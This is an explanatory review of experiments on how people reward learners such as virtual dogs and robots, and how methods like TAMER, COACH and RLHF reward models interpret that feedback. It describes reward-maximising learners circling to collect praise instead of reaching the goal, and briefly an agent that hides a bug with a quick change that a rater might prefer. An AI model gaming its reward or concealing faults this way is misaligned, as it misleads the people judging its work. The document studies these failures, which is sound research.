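In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online rated 24 single moves, each made by a different dog, which together covered every possible step in the garden. The rating slider ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. Thirty-six of the 39 produced at least one positive reward cycle. The researchers also asked participants which sequences of treatment a dog would like, and used the answers to check that participants thought the cycle would be worth it to the dog. The six-step loop described above earned an average of 1.20.

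About 15 of the participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it walked away from the house, which neither hypothesis had predicted. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or assuming that the dog could tell path from flowers. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of this experiment, found that only one of the 39 participants showed the pattern that suits a reward-maximising dog. The data are therefore stronger evidence against the reinforcement hypothesis than for this version of the communication hypothesis.

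This experiment also suggests that positive bias seems to come from the teaching situation. The average response across all the moves was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, so people punished about as much as they rewarded. They were rating a fixed set of moves by dogs they would never see again, whereas Sophie's players had a learner they could encourage or feel ignored by. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which part of the teaching situation is responsible for the bias.

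A slider that includes both praise and a biscuit is arguably ambiguous, because praise is a message and a biscuit is an incentive. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants, giving half a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half a purely verbal one. Positive cycles appeared for 36 of 40 people on the physical scale and 35 of 40 on the verbal one.

Teachers might still phase out their rewards once a dog has learned. To test this, the researchers had people teach a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it received. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop, and the 37 participants gave it an average total of 0.67. In a longer version with 41 people and seven perfect days, the average total for the loop was 0.19, which is not reliably different from zero. People still rewarded the intermediate steps, but less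 than before. This is the paper's best evidence that teachers adjust their rewards over time, though they did so only after a long run of perfect behaviour.

The final three experiments used dogs, or in one case a four-year-old boy called Alex, that actually learned from the feedback. Each had 180 participants, divided among six learning algorithms. Four algorithms maximised reward and two treated feedback as a message. Participants taught all the learners to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting those that treated feedback as a message to the goal. Many of the reward maximisers walked back and forth collecting praise. Their teachers did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps in response, and in one experiment they gave slightly more to the learners that were best at exploiting those rewards.

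All six algorithms eventually learned the task from a simulated teacher that rewarded only reaching the house and punished stepping into the garden or walking backwards. The participants could have taught them the same way with the buttons they had.

### Or do people assume a short-sighted learner?

A teacher who creates a positive reward cycle does not necessarily mean the rewards as messages. The teacher could intend a biscuit as an incentive and not notice that the dog will be back for another one six moves later. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. They tried to rule it out with the questions about what dogs like. For example, 35 of 39 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. But someone can believe this without believing that a dog plans a six-step walk to get the praise.

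The teacher might also assume that the learner does not look ahead. A reward maximiser with a discount factor of 0 considers only the immediate reward, so it does not seek out cycles. As Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2015, it learns the same thing from the feedback in these experiments as a learner that treats feedback as messages. The garden experiments can therefore rule out that teachers expect a far-sighted reward maximiser, but they cannot show whether teachers are communicating or giving incentives to a short-sighted one.

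Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, varied the discount factor directly. They reasoned that people will do best with the learner closest to what they already assume. They asked 791 people to each train three virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to head for the door from every tile, but it always started next to the door, so the teacher first had to drive it away and then teach it to come back.

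Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher can teach every Q-learner in this family equally fast. In this task, that takes 11 steps on average, whatever the discount factor. People had up to 40 steps to teach each dog, and some could preview how each slider position would change the dog's scores.

| Learner | Dogs trained, with preview | Dogs trained, without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
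| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| Message reader that adds up feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Message reader that averages feedback | 27% | 26% |

People were about twice as successful with the most short-sighted dog as with the most far-sighted one. Part of this gap may come from the slider, which limited rewards to between −1 and +1, whereas the proof allows rewards of any size. Still, the trend fits the idea that people expect a learner to respond to what they have just told it.

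The message readers did worse than the short-sighted Q-learners, which seems to contradict the garden experiments. Chuang and colleagues showed that the averaging message reader is itself a Q-learner with γ = 0, except that its learning rate falls as it gains experience, while the short-sighted Q-learner in the table has a fixed learning rate of 0.9. Suppose each dog receives +1 three times for going left and then −1. The averaging dog's score for going left is still +0.5, while the Q-learner's falls to −0.8. This task requires the teacher to reverse an earlier lesson, which puts a dog that holds on to old feedback at a disadvantage and may explain the message readers' worse results.

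The task is also awkward for teachers who use punishment to mean "wrong". To get the dog away from the door, they have to punish it for going home, the behaviour it should eventually learn. The result therefore doesn't refute the communication hypothesis, but it does show that a learner isn't necessarily easy to teach just because it interprets feedback as a message, and that responding quickly to the latest feedback can matter more.

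### What virtual dogs leave out

Because the learners were simulated, Ho and colleagues could show every teacher the same sequence of mistakes, and Chuang and colleagues could change only a dog's foresight. These controls, which would be impossible with real dogs, make the differences between groups who taught different algorithms the most reliable results here.

The absolute numbers are less reliable. Participants knew that the dogs were not real, so they felt no guilt about giving an electric shock, and most were earning a dollar or two for a short online task. The virtual dogs' rewards also came only from the teacher, whereas a real dog may enjoy being in the flower bed. Ho and colleagues suggest that real dogs and children probably treat feedback as communication, since people would otherwise be very bad at training them. They tested neither dogs nor children. They also did not tell participants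 that the learner was a robot or an AI system, so applying their results to machines requires a further inference.

### What people would do without a reward slider

In all these experiments, people were asked to give feedback on a scale. Kaochar and colleagues (2011) found that people who had other ways to teach never taught by feedback alone.

In August 2026, *Teaching is a Process* went further and removed the interface. Thirty-four paid volunteers watched videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot cleaned a room without hitting the furniture, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. After each of the six videos, participants wrote how they would help the robot learn, which produced 204 answers.

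The analysis sorted what they wrote into four parts: what made the teacher step in, the teacher's goal, the signal the teacher would send, and the overall strategy. Rewards and punishments were one of five kinds of signal. People also proposed corrections, demonstrations and information, such as a map of the room, and some chose to say nothing so that the robot could work things out alone.

The triggers are the most directly relevant to what a reward means. Participants judged a robot against both the task and its own earlier performance. The same clumsy push can therefore earn praise if the robot previously missed the box and criticism if it usually hits it. A learner that assumes a fixed reward for each action would treat these responses as inconsistent. Comparison with earlier performance may also help explain why rewards for the virtual dog fell once it had been perfect for several days.

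The participants described what they would do, so the study cannot show whether they would actually do it. The researchers deliberately left out live teaching because they think people adapt their methods to a real learner's faults. But adapting to the learner is a large part of teaching, as Sophie's players showed when they stopped giving object rewards. The categories also overlap, and one investigator did most of the sorting, although other researchers reviewed it.

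Some of the proposals could not be expressed through any feedback channel. Participants wanted to give the robot better sensors, attach a gripper to its arm, rewrite its learning algorithm, or take some of the vases out of the room.

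## What goes wrong when an algorithm takes human feedback literally?

The simplest way to learn from a teacher's rewards is to maximise them, as the virtual dogs did when they walked back and forth collecting praise. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had already described the general problem behind such loops, which they called "positive circuits".

### Why praise can keep a learner from the goal

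Their argument concerns episodic tasks, which end when the learner reaches the goal. Suppose the teacher gives an average reward of r per step, whether the learner is heading for the goal or wandering about. Reaching the goal in k steps is then worth

r + γr + … + γᵏ⁻¹r = r(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

and circling forever is worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

If the learner receives a positive reward r for praise at every step, circling forever is always worth more than reaching the goal, because reaching the goal ends the praise. With r = 1, a discount factor γ = 0.9 and the goal five steps away, circling is worth 10 and finishing is worth about 4.1, so the learner avoids the goal.

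The teacher could add a bonus for reaching the goal, but by the formulas it must exceed rγ/(1 − γ) to outweigh circling, however near the goal is. That is 9 in this example and 99 if γ is 0.99. If γ is 1, circling is worth an infinite amount and no bonus is large enough. Punishing a few of the steps may not help either, because the agent still gains from circling if the rewards around the circuit add up to more than zero.

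A learner with γ = 0 considers only immediate reward, so it doesn't seek out circuits. A teacher who gives reward generously can still teach it, as long as the right action gets more reward than the others.

Researchers seem to have been avoiding positive circuits without knowing it. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors from earlier work on human reward, and most were between 0.7 and 0.9 (Sophie's was 0.75). Learners with a programmed reward rarely use less than 0.9. One project with human reward did use 0.99, but its learner took a step every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away was still discounted to 13% of its value.

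### Testing the discount factor

Knox and Stone tested the argument on two tasks in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). In the first, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They fitted a separate model to the rewards that each of 19 people had given in an earlier experiment, then had a learner maximise each model's output at discount factors from 0 to 1.

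With the discount factor γ at 1, the car failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit under all 19 models, which is the worst possible score. With γ at 0.99, it failed under 18 of them. Yet under every model, the car received more reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing cars, and each repeated roughly the same loop. The cars had driven well at first and got worse later, so a teacher who checked early would have thought the training had worked.

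The 19 people had originally taught a learner with γ = 0, and might have rewarded a far-sighted car differently. In the second experiment, people therefore taught the same learner that their feedback was evaluated on. Forty-two people recruited online each taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The researchers randomly assigned each person's robot one of five discount factors.

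Robots reached the water less often as the discount factor (γ) rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not, with groups of seven to ten. In 35 of the 42 cases, the person's rewards contained at least one positive circuit. Even among people who mostly punished, half had created one.

People adjusted their feedback to the robot. Everyone who taught the γ = 0 robot gave more reward than punishment, while most people who taught a robot with a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One person whose robot had a γ of 0.9 complained that only the punishment key worked. In the virtual-dog experiments, by contrast, teachers hardly reacted to learners that exploited their praise. Part of the shift towards punishment could reflect the robots' behaviour, because a robot going in circles gives its teacher more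 to punish. The adjustment usually wasn't enough. Of the 14 people teaching at 0.99 or 1, 10 still left a positive circuit.

### Predicting the teacher's reward

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, deliberately sets γ to 0. It first works out which action each reward was for. People press the button slightly late, so the maze version spread each reward over the robot's actions from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. TAMER then fits a model that predicts how much reward the person would give for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

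This turns a planning problem into a prediction problem, which is much easier. But it requires teachers to think through the consequences themselves, because TAMER treats +1 for a step as meaning that the step is good all things considered. A teacher who stays quiet until the robot reaches the water and then gives a large reward teaches TAMER little except the last step. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the method forces people to micromanage.

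TAMER also learns which actions to take without learning the goal of the task. If someone blocks the usual route, its predictions contain no information that the water is the goal.

### Letting the praise continue after the goal

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, a learner that plans ahead. It keeps TAMER's reward predictor and adds value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state from the states that can follow it. To deal with positive circuits, they made the task continuing, so when the robot reaches the water, it reappears at the start and goes on earning reward.

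Reaching the goal then no longer ends the praise. If the teacher adds c to the feedback on every step, every policy gains the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the teacher's overall generosity cannot change which policy is best. In the earlier example, walking to the goal over and over is worth 10, the same as circling, so a little extra praise for the right steps makes walking to the goal the better policy. VI-TAMER therefore assumes less about the teacher, who can be as generous as they like as long as good behaviour earns more praise than bad.

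Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 people. Success no longer depended on the discount factor, γ, as long as it was below 1. Of the 23 people who taught the robot with γ = 0.99, 19 got it to the water all five times within the limit of 300 steps.

They then gave the successfully trained robots two new tests. In the first, they started each robot from each of ten squares that were not on the best route, and 18 of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found the water from all ten. In the second, they blocked the route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found a way round, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Some robots may have explored more of the maze during training than others, which makes the first test harder to interpret. Still, the results suggest that people's rewards can teach a learner where the goal is, even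 when the people are mostly commenting on individual steps.

The repair worked because the maze was small enough for the robot to update its estimates for all 30 squares about 40 times per step. In a larger task, a learner has to concentrate its updates on states near its current position. When Knox and Stone imposed that restriction in the same maze, the median robot took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 without it. They suspect generous teachers are again part of the reason. Every square starts with an estimated value of zero, and praise raises the values of squares near the robot, so the familiar part of the maze looks better than the part it hasn't seen.

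### Feedback as a comment on current behaviour

TAMER and VI-TAMER assume that a teacher's reward depends only on the action and the state. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether it also depends on how the learner usually behaves.

Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed them examples. The bad dog walked straight through the green, the alright dog took a needlessly long way round it, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, all the dogs took the long way round, so everyone rated the same first step.

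People rated this step on a scale from −50 to +50. The average was +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −10.8 if it had behaved well and −18.3 if its behavior had been alright all along. On average, then, people praised the action when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people's feedback reflects how an action compares with what the learner normally does.

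In reinforcement learning, this comparison is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-term value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average value of what the learner currently does there. Suppose the dog can go through the green squares (value 0), take the long way round (value 6) or take the shortest route (value 10). The table shows the feedback a teacher would give for each choice at three stages of training if feedback followed the advantage exactly.

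| What the dog now usually does | V(s) | Through the green | Long way round | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks through the green | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Takes the long way round | 6 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Takes the shortest route | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The teacher gives the shortest route +10 when it is new, +4 when the dog has half learned the task, and nothing once it is routine. Feedback on the long route changes from praise to silence to criticism. The task and the teacher's wishes are the same in every row.

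The dog experiment fits this account only partly. A dog that had always taken the long way round should have earned zero for doing it again, but it received the harshest average feedback of the three. The participants training it may have been losing patience with the repeated mistake. The results are good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence that it follows the advantage formula.

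### Learning from the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built the advantage into a learner called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Its policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after each action it changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

where f is the teacher's feedback, α is the learning rate and π(s, a) is the probability of the action the learner has just taken. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that makes this action more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters that way and negative feedback moves them the other way. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the fact that the learner tries its favourite actions more often. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would make it better.

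The researchers also used COACH to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. A person who reacts 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late is responding to a decision made 6 to 24 steps earlier, so this version of COACH applies the feedback to earlier actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended the method to learners that see only raw images, using the video game Minecraft as the test environment.

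A teacher has to know the learner's current policy to give feedback that matches the advantage. The teacher can't look inside the learner, so they have to infer the policy by watching what the learner does.

### What silence means

In the table above, a zero stands for silence. COACH multiplies its update by the feedback, so silence changes nothing and the dog keeps taking the shortest route. A teacher can therefore stop praising a behavior once the dog has learned it.

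TAMER can treat silence in two ways, depending on a setting. The version used for the mountain-car models updated its predictions only when a reward arrived. The maze version updated them at every step, so it counted silence as a reward of zero. Suppose the dog learns in this second way, and predicts +0.8 for the shortest route and +0.5 for the long way round, which the teacher praised early on. If each silent trip moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards zero, the prediction for the shortest route falls to +0.41 after three trips. The dog has not tried the long way round since it was praised, so that prediction is still +0.5 and the longer route now looks better. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a similar case in their robot experiments, where TAMER unlearned behaviour because it did not allow for praise that fades.

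Robert Loftin, one of the COACH researchers, had worked with colleagues on a method called SABL that treats silence as evidence about the teacher's wishes. It works from how often the teacher stays silent after a correct action and how often after a wrong one. Imagine one teacher who praises 80% of correct actions but punishes only 10% of mistakes, and so is silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of mistakes. If the learner initially thinks an action is as likely to be right as wrong, this teacher's silence lowers the probability that it was right to

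0.2/(0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%

Another teacher praises only 10% of correct actions and punishes 80% of mistakes. By the same calculation, the chance that an action was correct when this teacher stays silent is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. Silence from this teacher therefore signals approval, whereas from the first teacher it was a mild reprimand. If a teacher is equally likely to stay silent after a correct action and after a mistake, silence carries no information.

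Loftin and colleagues attribute a teacher's silence to the teacher's habits, while MacGlashan and colleagues, in COACH, attribute it to how much the learner has improved. Both explanations can be true of the same person, but neither covers a teacher who has got tired or looked away. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that fatigue could explain why people gave less feedback over time in earlier studies, so their dog experiment tested whether the feedback changed sign.

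Another option is to measure the teacher's reaction directly. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to use brain signals as feedback, including a response that scalp electrodes can detect within half a second of a person noticing an error. The person doesn't have to decide to press anything, which avoids the ambiguity of silence, but the signal is noisy because it is mixed with a lot of other brain activity.

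### Matching the learner to the feedback

Each of these learners works well if its teacher model is right. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when that model is wrong, considering three kinds of teacher. The first gives the task's immediate reward, such as the points an action scores. The second gives 1 if the action matches the policy the teacher has in mind and 0 if it doesn't. The third gives the advantage.

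| Learner | Immediate reward | Right or wrong (1 or 0) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learns the best policy | Learns the teacher's policy | Worked in a simple test, but without a proof |
| TAMER | Fails, because it ignores later rewards | Learns the teacher's policy | Should work in theory, but struggled in the test |
| COACH | Can settle on a bad policy | Can settle on a bad policy | Converges |
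| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |

COACH can choose the wrong action when the feedback is immediate reward, because it ignores the discount factor. Suppose going left earns 4 now and 10 on the next step, while going right earns 10 now and nothing afterwards. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it always goes left. Shah and colleagues propose a variant, E-COACH, that multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start of the episode. They prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback, although it may converge to a policy that is better only than similar policies.

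Q-learning's guarantee for right-or-wrong feedback doesn't extend to the episodic tasks that Knox and Stone studied, where positive circuits can still arise. Shah and colleagues argue that a learner that always follows the teacher's policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + … and that every wrong action removes a term from this sum. But the sum goes on forever only if correct actions keep earning feedback, as in a continuing task. If the task ends at the goal, the sum stops there. In the garden with the virtual dog, the direct route would earn 3.44 from a teacher who gives 1 or 0, and the six-step loop through the flowers would earn 7.04, so Q-learning would choose the loop. The proof for E-COACH uses the same sum and has the same limit.

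Shah and colleagues ran their test on a 10 × 10 grid with simulated teachers that were perfectly consistent. They also note evidence from Ho and colleagues that people rarely give the task's immediate reward as feedback, so TAMER's and COACH's failures with that kind of feedback may matter less in practice than they appear to in the table. An engineer still has to choose a learner before knowing how the teacher will give feedback, and may have to guess.

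### Which wrong guess is safer?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the guess that a robot learning from demonstrations makes about how its teacher chooses them. A literal teacher just does the task well, while a pedagogic teacher chooses the demonstration that will teach the robot the most. The robot is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of teacher it assumes it has.

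In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and has to infer from one demonstration whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal teacher is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both teachers take the pavement. Suppose the robot sees the teacher take the pavement. If it assumes a literal teacher and was undecided beforehand, it concludes that grass is forbidden with a probability of 2/3, because a literal teacher would still take the pavement half the time if grass were allowed. A robot that assumes a pedagogic teacher is certain that grass is forbidden, since the teacher would otherwise have walked on it.

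A literal robot learning from a pedagogic teacher draws the right conclusion, but with less confidence than it could have. If the robot is pedagogic and the teacher literal, half of the demonstrations given when the lawn is permitted leave the robot certain of a false conclusion.

Milli and Dragan proved that the order is the same in any task where the person and the robot share one payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's conclusion. Writing U(teacher, robot) for that payoff:

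U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first step holds because a pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic teacher. The middle step holds because a pedagogic teacher teaches a literal robot at least as well as a literal teacher does. The last step holds because a literal robot is the best response to a literal teacher. So the worst result a literal robot can get is at least as good as the worst a pedagogic robot can get. A pedagogic robot should still do at least as well as a literal one with a pedagogic teacher, so the proof doesn't make the literal robot the better choice for every teacher.

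The pedagogic robot lost even that advantage with real people. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from 60 people who had walked through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the walker two points. Some participants earned money only for their own walk. The others knew that another person would watch the walk to learn which colours were safe, and they earned a bonus for that person's score. The pedagogic robot did worst with the people who were just walking, as expected from the proof. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with the people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant.

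The pedagogic robot used an established psychological model, with settings chosen to fit these same demonstrations. Milli and Dragan suggest that people differ in how pedagogic they are, and that this variation does the most harm to the robot that relies on pedagogy. They found some support for this explanation. Having the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was did not help. They also showed that a model can get better at predicting what people do while the robot using it gets worse at working out what they want.

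A literal robot in Milli and Dragan's sense needs only a person who does the task reasonably well, whereas a learner that maximises praise needs one who has made sure that no loop in the task gives a net positive reward. Milli and Dragan's result therefore need not conflict with the positive circuits, which come from taking praise at face value. Their experiment used demonstrations, so it supports only by analogy modest assumptions about people who teach by reward.

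### When the teacher misjudges the learner

A teacher can also be wrong about the learner. Suppose a teacher believes that the dog in the earlier table has mastered the shortest route, and so gives −4 when it goes the long way round. If the dog in fact still walks through the green, the long way round is an improvement and should have received +6. COACH will instead make it less likely. Removing noise from the feedback would not fix this, because the feedback accurately reflects what the teacher believes.

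In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (August 2026), Dallas, Dallas and Louie looked for mismatches of this kind in 20 studies of people teaching robots. For each study, they compared when the robot actually updated with when it seemed to the teacher to be updating. Some robots never learned from the session, some updated at every step, and others updated once at the end or between attempts.

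In three of the studies, the teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing because of scripted movements, gaze or other responses from robots that were not learning. These changes had no effect on what the robots would do later. Conversely, a robot that updates constantly may seem to have learned nothing until the change is big enough to see.

Robots that updated only after all the teaching was over tended to receive repetitive demonstrations. One study reduced this repetition by having the robot move to a new position between demonstrations, which gave teachers the false impression that it was learning as they taught. The teachers cared more about giving varied examples, and the robot performed better because it needed that variety. The same impression could do harm with a learner like COACH, whose teachers base each signal on what they think it has already learned.

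Dallas and colleagues describe their review as preliminary. They ran no experiments and took the studies they reviewed from the reference list of one earlier article. Several of their conclusions rest on only three or four studies. For instance, they suggest that the timing of feedback matters more than the amount, but the robots they compare also differed in their tasks and learning methods.

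## Do the same mismatches appear when language models are trained on human preferences?

A person who teaches a robot can watch it, even if they misjudge when it is learning. The people whose judgements train language models usually read two answers, pick the better one and go on to the next pair. Developers later train the model on a large collection of these choices. This removes some of the mismatches seen with robots and virtual dogs, but makes others harder for the teacher to notice.

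### How RLHF turns choices into rewards

Developers start with a language model that already writes reasonable answers because it was trained to imitate examples. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses between them. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People judge answers only in the comparison stage, and the reward model's scores replace their judgements after that.

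To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises this to 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B.

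*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the teacher model behind this. Each option has some worth to the rater, random noise distorts how the rater perceives that worth, and the rater picks whichever option seems better. In the Bradley–Terry version, only the difference in worth affects the choice, and the noise is independent from one judgement to the next, so errors should average out as more people give more judgements.

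Errors that most raters share do not average out. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Hiring more raters makes the estimate of this gap more precise but does not reverse it.

### Reward collected or decisions made

RLHF can also train robots and game agents, with raters comparing short segments of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment that collects more reward, and researchers call this total its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measured this by regret, which is how much a segment costs compared with the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

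regret = V*(start) − (reward collected + V*(end))

where V* is the most reward the learner could still collect from a given position.

In a simplified version of their delivery game, a van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The van starts six moves from the destination. The only coin is off the route, and the detour to fetch it would lose more points than the coin adds, so the highest possible score is 50 − 6 = 44. A rater compares two segments of three moves each.

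| Segment | Reward collected | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives away from the destination and picks up the coin | −2 | 44 | 41 | 5 |
| Drives towards the destination | −3 | 44 | 47 | 0 |

The formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first segment if they judge by partial return, but over 99% will prefer the second if they judge by regret. A learner that assumes partial return would take a preference for the second segment as evidence that coins are worth less than they are, or that driving on empty road is pleasant.

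Regret is closely related to the advantage, which MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain the feedback people gave to virtual dogs. A segment's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages with the sign reversed, except that each action is compared with the best possible policy instead of the learner's current one.

Knox and colleagues tested which account fits real choices by teaching people the rules and payoffs of a 10 × 10 delivery map and then asking them to compare segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average penalty was 0.62 with partial return and 0.57 with regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. People's choices also depended on how good a position the van ended up in, even when the difference in reward collected was the same.

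This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward within a segment, but regret is far from a complete account of their choices. A penalty of 0.57 corresponds to a probability of about 57% for the person's actual choice, and 0.62 to about 54%. Regret also assumes that people can recognise the best move, and Knox and colleagues had deliberately made that difficult on this map.

Learning by regret led to near-optimal driving more often than learning by partial return when the set of preferences was small, but both methods succeeded with large sets. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the results of partial return. Without that batch, partial return did worse than driving at random.

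One cause of its difficulties is the problem of positive circuits, which Knox and Stone had studied. Suppose a learner loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If it instead gained 1 point per step, the partial returns of any two segments of equal length would rise by the same amount, so the difference between them and the predicted choices would stay the same. But the learner would then do best by never reaching the goal. The comparisons therefore can't be used to determine whether the learner should finish the task, even if people judge exactly by partial return.

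This problem mostly does not arise with language models, because developers usually treat a whole answer as one action. The two answers being compared start from the same prompt and end the episode, so the best possible total reward is the same for both. The answer with the higher reward therefore also has the lower regret, and the reward and regret accounts predict the same choice. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when an algorithm treats choices based on regret as if they were based on reward, a mistake that is harmless when each answer is a single action.

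The difference between judging immediate results and judging decisions also matters if raters compare parts of a conversation or of an agent's work. One coding agent might spend ten minutes finding the cause of a bug while another makes a quick change that hides it. A rater who sees only those ten minutes could prefer the second agent for its immediate result or the first for its decisions.

### Training people to fit the formula

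When a teacher model is poor, most researchers look for a better one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people answer. They used the delivery game again, so participants knew the payoffs and the researchers could check how well the learner recovered them.

In the first experiment, people saw each segment's partial return or regret while they compared segments. The researchers didn't tell them to use these numbers, but their choices moved towards whichever measure they saw. This shows that people can be influenced. However, the method can't be used in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the learner is supposed to find.

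In the second experiment, people were taught to calculate one of the measures and use it to choose. In a variant, people were taught in the delivery game and then tested in a spaceship game with different payoffs. The third experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the others asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

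| Intervention | Intended measure | People per group | Did choices move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in another game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
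| Training in another game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

When people were trained to judge by partial return, they did what the algorithm assumed, but the learned reward still got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the same gap in partial return that can hide whether a learner should finish its task. Getting people to follow a teacher model therefore helps only if their answers, interpreted through that model, contain enough information about what they want.

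Regret training may have failed to transfer to the spaceship game because calculating regret is tiring. It requires working out the best route from two positions, and people trained to do this reported more trouble concentrating. But untrained people already chose in a way that fitted regret fairly well, so there was also less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret intuitively.

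They also tried rewording the question in a game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. A good decision could therefore have a bad result, so they separated regret from a measure that credits the van for where it actually ends up. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour that second measure, but it significantly increased the fit with regret instead.

Most of these groups had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests compared individual choices, about 50 per person, so we can learn little from their p-values about how much another ten people might differ. The payoffs were also fixed and known, so the researchers could say they had changed how people expressed a preference without changing the preference itself. When raters compare essays, there is no agreed score to check this against. A new question could make their answers easier to predict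 by leading them to ignore something they care about.

### When raters reward what looks right

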